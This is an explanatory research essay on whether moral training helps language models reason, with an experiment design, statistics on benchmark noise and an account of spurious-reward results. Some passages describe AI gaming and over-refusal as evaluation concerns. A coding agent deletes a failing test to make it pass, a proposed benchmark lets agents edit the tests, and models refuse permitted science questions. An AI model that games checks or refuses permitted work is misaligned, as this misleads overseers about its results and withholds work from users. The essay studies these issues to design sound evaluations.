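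Finally, a person who considers cheating has something to lose and may feel guilt or fear. Somatic markers, if they exist, depend on such feelings, and it is unsettled whether a model has any counterpart to those feelings. A model can call an act disgusting because many people have written sentences like that, even if nothing in it works like disgust. Moral training might therefore teach a model the vocabulary of human conscience without the mechanism that affects human choices. If training did reproduce the mechanism, it might also reproduce less helpful parts of human moral thinking, such as the outrage at Robert for thinking too long.

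### When discarding options helps

The pruning argument is the part of the analogy most likely to apply to models. Suppose a shop owner can't pay the rent and has ten ways to raise the money. Three of them are immoral: lying to the bank, withholding wages and selling faulty stock. If each option takes two minutes to assess, ignoring the immoral ones cuts the total from 20 minutes to 14.

Ignoring some options narrows a search more when a plan has several steps. With ten options at each of three steps, there are 10³ = 1,000 possible plans. Ignoring three options at each step leaves 7³ = 343, about a third as many.

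But ignoring an option has to take less time than assessing it. If a model lists all ten options and checks whether each is moral, it does ten checks to avoid three assessments. In the single-step example, this saves time only if a check takes less than 36 seconds (six minutes divided by ten). People mostly avoid these checks because the immoral options never occur to them. A moral instruction in a prompt could instead add work if it led the model to write about immoral options just to reject them. This extra work would be the small positive tax that one of AE Studio's readers had described.

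A student could solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by factoring, using the quadratic formula, completing the square or trying small whole numbers. None of these methods is immoral, so checking them with a moral filter would take time and rule none out. The same is true of nearly every problem in GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME. If a model's score on these tests rose after moral training, discarding immoral options could not be the reason.

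Practical planning is different because some effective actions are wrong. An agent asked to make a failing software test pass can repair the program or delete the test. If it never considers deleting the test, it can spend all its effort on the repair. Its score might not improve, however, because a poorly designed benchmark could count a deleted test as a success. The agent must also be able to imagine wrongdoing by others, or it will guard poorly against fraud and theft.

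Moral constraints may help a model plan, but there is no direct evidence that they do. In the coding-agent experiment by Liang and colleagues, values about the welfare of others did not improve the agent's programs. But the agent's task was to pack circles into a square, which offers few opportunities to do wrong, so the experiment was unlikely to detect any benefit from pruning immoral options.

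## What an experiment would have to show

Researchers could test the claim by training versions of one model that differ only in the subject of the added text, then comparing their scores on problems unrelated to morality. Five versions would be enough for a first test. The design is simple, but any effect is probably small, and many kinds of error could produce a false gain.

### Five versions of one model

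Each training example would have a request, a first draft, some reasoning about the draft, and a revised answer. Suppose a shop has sent a parcel late and the manager asks for an email to the customer. The table shows what the reasoning might contain.

| Version | Reasoning about the draft email |
|---|---|
| No added data | – |
| General critique | The draft gives no new delivery date, so the customer can't plan |
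| Arbitrary harmless rules | The shop's style guide wants the year before the month, and the draft has it after |
| Moral data with reasons | Blaming the courier would be a lie, which could cost the courier work and mislead the customer |
| Moral data without reasons | The rule forbids blaming anyone who is not at fault, and the second sentence breaks it |

In the moral versions, the manager asks the model to blame the courier, although the warehouse caused the delay. In the control versions, the manager asks only for an apology. If the control versions also asked the model to blame the courier, they would teach it to lie, and any gap in results might come from the harm done by learning to lie.

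The arbitrary rules need the most careful design. A model can apply a rule about dates mechanically, whereas a moral rule usually requires it to understand the situation. If the models given moral rules did better, the reason might be the harder practice rather than the moral content. Some of the arbitrary rules should therefore require thought too, such as a rule to mention the people in a story in order of age when the text only hints at their ages. The arbitrary rules should also sometimes stop the model from doing what the user asked, as moral rules do.

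The four added datasets should have the same number of tokens, the same format and the same average length of reasoning. Moral data without reasons would be shorter, but the model could make up the length by checking each sentence of the draft against the rule. The model should write all four datasets in its own words, because unfamiliar wording can damage reasoning whatever the subject. If researchers mix in mathematics problems to protect the model's ability, every version has to get the same problems.

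### What each comparison rules out

The claim predicts that both moral versions will beat the arbitrary-rule version on non-moral problems. The other comparisons help to explain the result.

| Comparison | What the gap measures |
|---|---|
| General critique and no added data | Further training, plus practice in criticism |
| Arbitrary rules and no added data | Further training, plus practice in following rules |
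| Moral data with reasons and arbitrary rules | Moral content, if the arbitrary rules have reasons too |
| Moral data with and without reasons | Explaining the rules |
| Moral data with reasons and general critique | Whether moral data is a better use of training than ordinary criticism |

The design has a weakness in the third row. If the arbitrary rules come without reasons, the version with moral reasons differs from that condition in both the kind of rule and the presence of reasons, so the explanations alone might produce a gain. A sixth version would solve the problem by giving practical reasons for the arbitrary rules, such as that the shop's software sorts dates by year. Researchers could then test both kinds of rule with and without reasons.

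Researchers should also decide in advance how large a gain would matter. Suppose they choose 2 percentage points.

| Result on non-moral problems | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| Both moral versions beat the arbitrary-rule version by 2 points or more, in several model families | Strong support |
| Only the moral version with reasons does so | Support if arbitrary rules with reasons don't do as well |
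| The moral versions beat the version with no added data but only match the arbitrary-rule version | The claim is weaker, because the training explains the gain |
| The data rule out an advantage of 2 points over the arbitrary-rule version | The claim is false for gains of that size, in the models and tasks tested |
| The data are compatible with both no advantage and one of 2 points | No conclusion |

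The last two results are easy to confuse. A small experiment that finds no significant difference has not refuted anything.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that sets such limits beforehand. The method also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference, and positive controls, which check that the test can detect a known effect. As a positive control here, researchers could train one more version on critiques of mathematical solutions, which have raised mathematics scores before. If the experiment didn't detect that gain, a null result for the moral data would be weak evidence that the data had no effect.

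### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed how misleading a rise in scores can be without such controls. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. In one variant, a program rewarded each answer with 50% probability, whether or not it was correct. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

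| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, but they nearly always failed outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues tried four Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two OLMo2 models with 7 billion. With spurious rewards, these models either barely improved or got worse.

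Much of Qwen's gain seems to come from writing Python code more often. Before the training, 65% of its answers already included code, although it couldn't run the code. It answered 60.9% of problems correctly when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) With random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6%. Making Qwen begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

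It is less obvious why random rewards would strengthen any habit. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same problem, so random rewards should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. They calculate that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to write. When they removed the limit, the model's scores rose or fell by chance.

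*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, considers the question open. One rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Another explanation is that strong models can gain from random rewards regardless of clipping. As evidence for this, other researchers have found gains outside the Qwen family.

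The starting score was probably also too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain on Qwen but not on Llama, and found that the untrained Qwen model does much worse with the official chat format. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 64.3% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark. The score after random rewards (49.4 + 21.4 = 70.8%) is only 6.5 points higher. The two teams used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the improvement was in answering in the right form. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original has a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

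If the experiment uses reinforcement learning, it needs another control that gives out the same number of moral rewards but assigns them to answers at random. Without it, a team that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for kindness and saw its score rise by 15 points might easily credit the kindness, even if random rewards would have raised it as much. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines, along with tests on several model families.

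The prompts used in training matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. If only the moral data mentioned careful step-by-step reasoning, that wording could produce a gain by itself.

### How many questions the test needs

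Even a fair comparison can mislead if the test is too small. The standard error is about 3.5 points for a model that scores 58% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and 8.9 points for one that scores 40% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

In the Safety Tax experiment, for example, the 10-point AIME loss after training on reasoned refusals is a difference of three problems. Even if the trained model failed three problems that the original had solved and solved no new ones, this would be weak evidence, because three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all match.

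Small gains deserve the same caution. Shen and colleagues' confidence-based training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 by 2.2 points, which is 11 problems, or about one standard error.

To plan a test, researchers choose the smallest difference δ they want to detect and the probability of detecting it, called the power. For 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of questions is

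n = 2.8² × V / δ²,

where 2.8 is the sum of two values from the normal distribution (1.96 and 0.84) and V is the variance of the difference on one question.

If two models answer separate sets of questions and both score near 80%, V is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Detecting a difference of 2 points then requires 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.02², or about 6,270 questions per model.

Fewer questions are needed if both models answer the same ones, because most questions are easy for both or hard for both. Suppose the moral version alone is right on 6% of the questions and the control alone is right on 4%. Then exactly one model is right on 10% of the questions, V is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, and about 1,950 questions are enough.

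The experiment would need a larger collection of hard problems than GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond provide. Together they have 2,017 questions, which is barely enough. Strong current models already solve nearly all of GSM8K, so it leaves little room for improvement.

With 1,950 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 points on either side of the measured difference. If the moral and arbitrary-rule versions tie, the interval runs from −1.4 to +1.4, which rules out a gain of 2 points. If the moral version leads by 1 point, the interval runs from −0.4 to +2.4, and the result is inconclusive.

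Asking each question several times lets a test detect smaller differences, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. With one answer per question, the smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question reduce this to 7.5 points. On Miller's assumptions, even unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6 points, because the test would still have only 198 questions.

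Five versions also allow ten pairwise comparisons. If these were independent and no version had a real advantage, testing each at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Researchers should therefore name the main comparison in advance or correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such corrections, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction.

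### Repeating the tests and the training

Reasoning models generate text partly at random, so the same model gets different scores on different runs. A number called a seed determines the random choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. Changing the hardware moved one model's average on AIME 2024 by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

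Some published gains disappeared in these repeated tests. The published gains for OpenRS, a set of three models trained by reinforcement learning, were 10 to 15 points on some benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the three models on AIME 2024, the models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%, compared with 28.7% for the model they were trained from. None of the differences was statistically significant.

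Even ten runs may not settle a close comparison. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can look quite different. Repeated tests of one trained model also can't show whether the training would work again, because training has its own random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. Researchers therefore have to train each version several times.

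The experiment could require many training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, found that changing the training seed affected the results more than any change to the data or the method. It estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points about 40. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect of 2 points would take about 100 runs per version (40 × (3.2/2)²), or about 500 for five versions.

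That estimate may be too pessimistic for other models. The Greek study mostly used models that send each token through only some of their parameters, which might make training less stable. If scores across repeated training runs had a standard deviation of 1 point, about four runs per version would be enough to detect a 2-point effect. A pilot study with the arbitrary-rule data could measure this variation before anyone trains a moral version.

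### Why a correlation between models is not enough

It would be much easier to compare existing models and see whether the safer ones reason better. *Safetywashing* (2024) made a similar comparison across dozens of chat models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability and training compute. Some safety benchmarks of that time therefore largely measured ability. But scores on MoReBench, a more recent test, had almost no correlation with ability.

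Even a strong correlation can hide a loss. In this invented example, safety training costs every model 3 points of reasoning:

| Model | Safety score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 40 |
| Small, with safety training | 55 | 37 |
| Medium | 70 | 60 |
| Medium, with safety training | 75 | 57 |
| Large | 90 | 80 |
| Large, with safety training | 95 | 77 |

In every matched pair, the safer model reasons worse. Yet across the six models, safety and reasoning have a correlation of 0.97, because both improve with size. That correlation alone could be mistaken for evidence that safety improves reasoning. The five-version design avoids this mistake by comparing versions of the same model.

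### Refusals and filters

A benchmark usually counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers all 198 questions on GPQA Diamond and gets 139 right, or 70.2%. After safety training, it refuses 18 questions about chemistry and biology and gets 126 of the remaining 180 right. Its score falls to 63.6%. But if the original model also got 126 of those 180 right, the trained model does just as well overall on the questions it answers.

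Safeguards can affect a model's score even when its parameters stay the same. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1, which is available to everyone, has additional safeguards that block some tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

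On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored 45% and 42%. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score, so the 5.1-point gap between the newer models is about two standard errors of the difference, and chance may explain some of it.

The safeguards probably explain much of the rest of the gap. When they intervened, a weaker Claude model took over in most of Anthropic's tests, but in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, the task scored zero. The gap can't come from training that damaged Fable's reasoning, because Mythos has the same parameters. Comparing the two also doesn't show whether moral training affects reasoning, since both had the same training.

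The effect can be far larger on a science test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the earlier Fable 5's results on GPQA Diamond, as measured by the testing company Vals AI. The model scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither figure measures Fable 5's reasoning, because the first includes another model's answers and the second penalises Fable 5 for questions it didn't attempt.

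The five-version experiment should therefore report the refusal rate separately and compare accuracy only on questions that every version answered. If each version were scored on just the questions it answered, a version that refused the hardest ones would seem to reason better.

Missing answers can cause the same problem without any refusal. In the Greek study, one model reasoned about the questions, but 70% of its answers lacked the final line that the scoring program needed. Extra training on the format reduced this to 26%. A version that writes longer solutions may also reach the length limit before it answers, so researchers should set a generous limit and record how often each version reaches it.

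### Which models and problems to use

The experiment would need more than one model, because the results may depend on model size. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards, and small models also seem easier to damage with fine-tuning. A reasonable experiment might use three sizes from each of two model families, with five versions of each model and four training runs per version, for a total of 120 trained models. At the speed of the Safety Tax experiment, fine-tuning them would take about 20 hours on eight GPUs. The tests would probably cost more than the training, since having each trained model answer 2,000 questions ten times would produce 2.4 million answers.

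The mathematics problems should be newer than the models' training data. Several models in Hochlehnert and colleagues' study improved on AIME 2024 but little or not at all on AIME 2025. Similarly, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points on the 2024 problems with random rewards, while the weak and spurious rewards changed its score on the 2025 problems by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The pruning argument applies mainly to practical planning, so mathematics alone would be a poor test of it. Researchers could give an agent broken programs to repair, each within a fixed token limit. The agent could edit the tests that check the program in half of the tasks but not in the other half. Researchers would then use a hidden set of tests to check whether each repair worked.

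If the pruning argument is right, the moral versions should have a larger advantage over the arbitrary-rule version when cheating is possible. But a model that cheats will also fail the hidden tests, so a better score might only reflect greater honesty. To look for better reasoning, researchers could compare how many tokens each version uses on the tasks that every version solves without cheating. They should also include tasks such as finding fraud in a set of accounts, where ignoring dishonest options could be a handicap.
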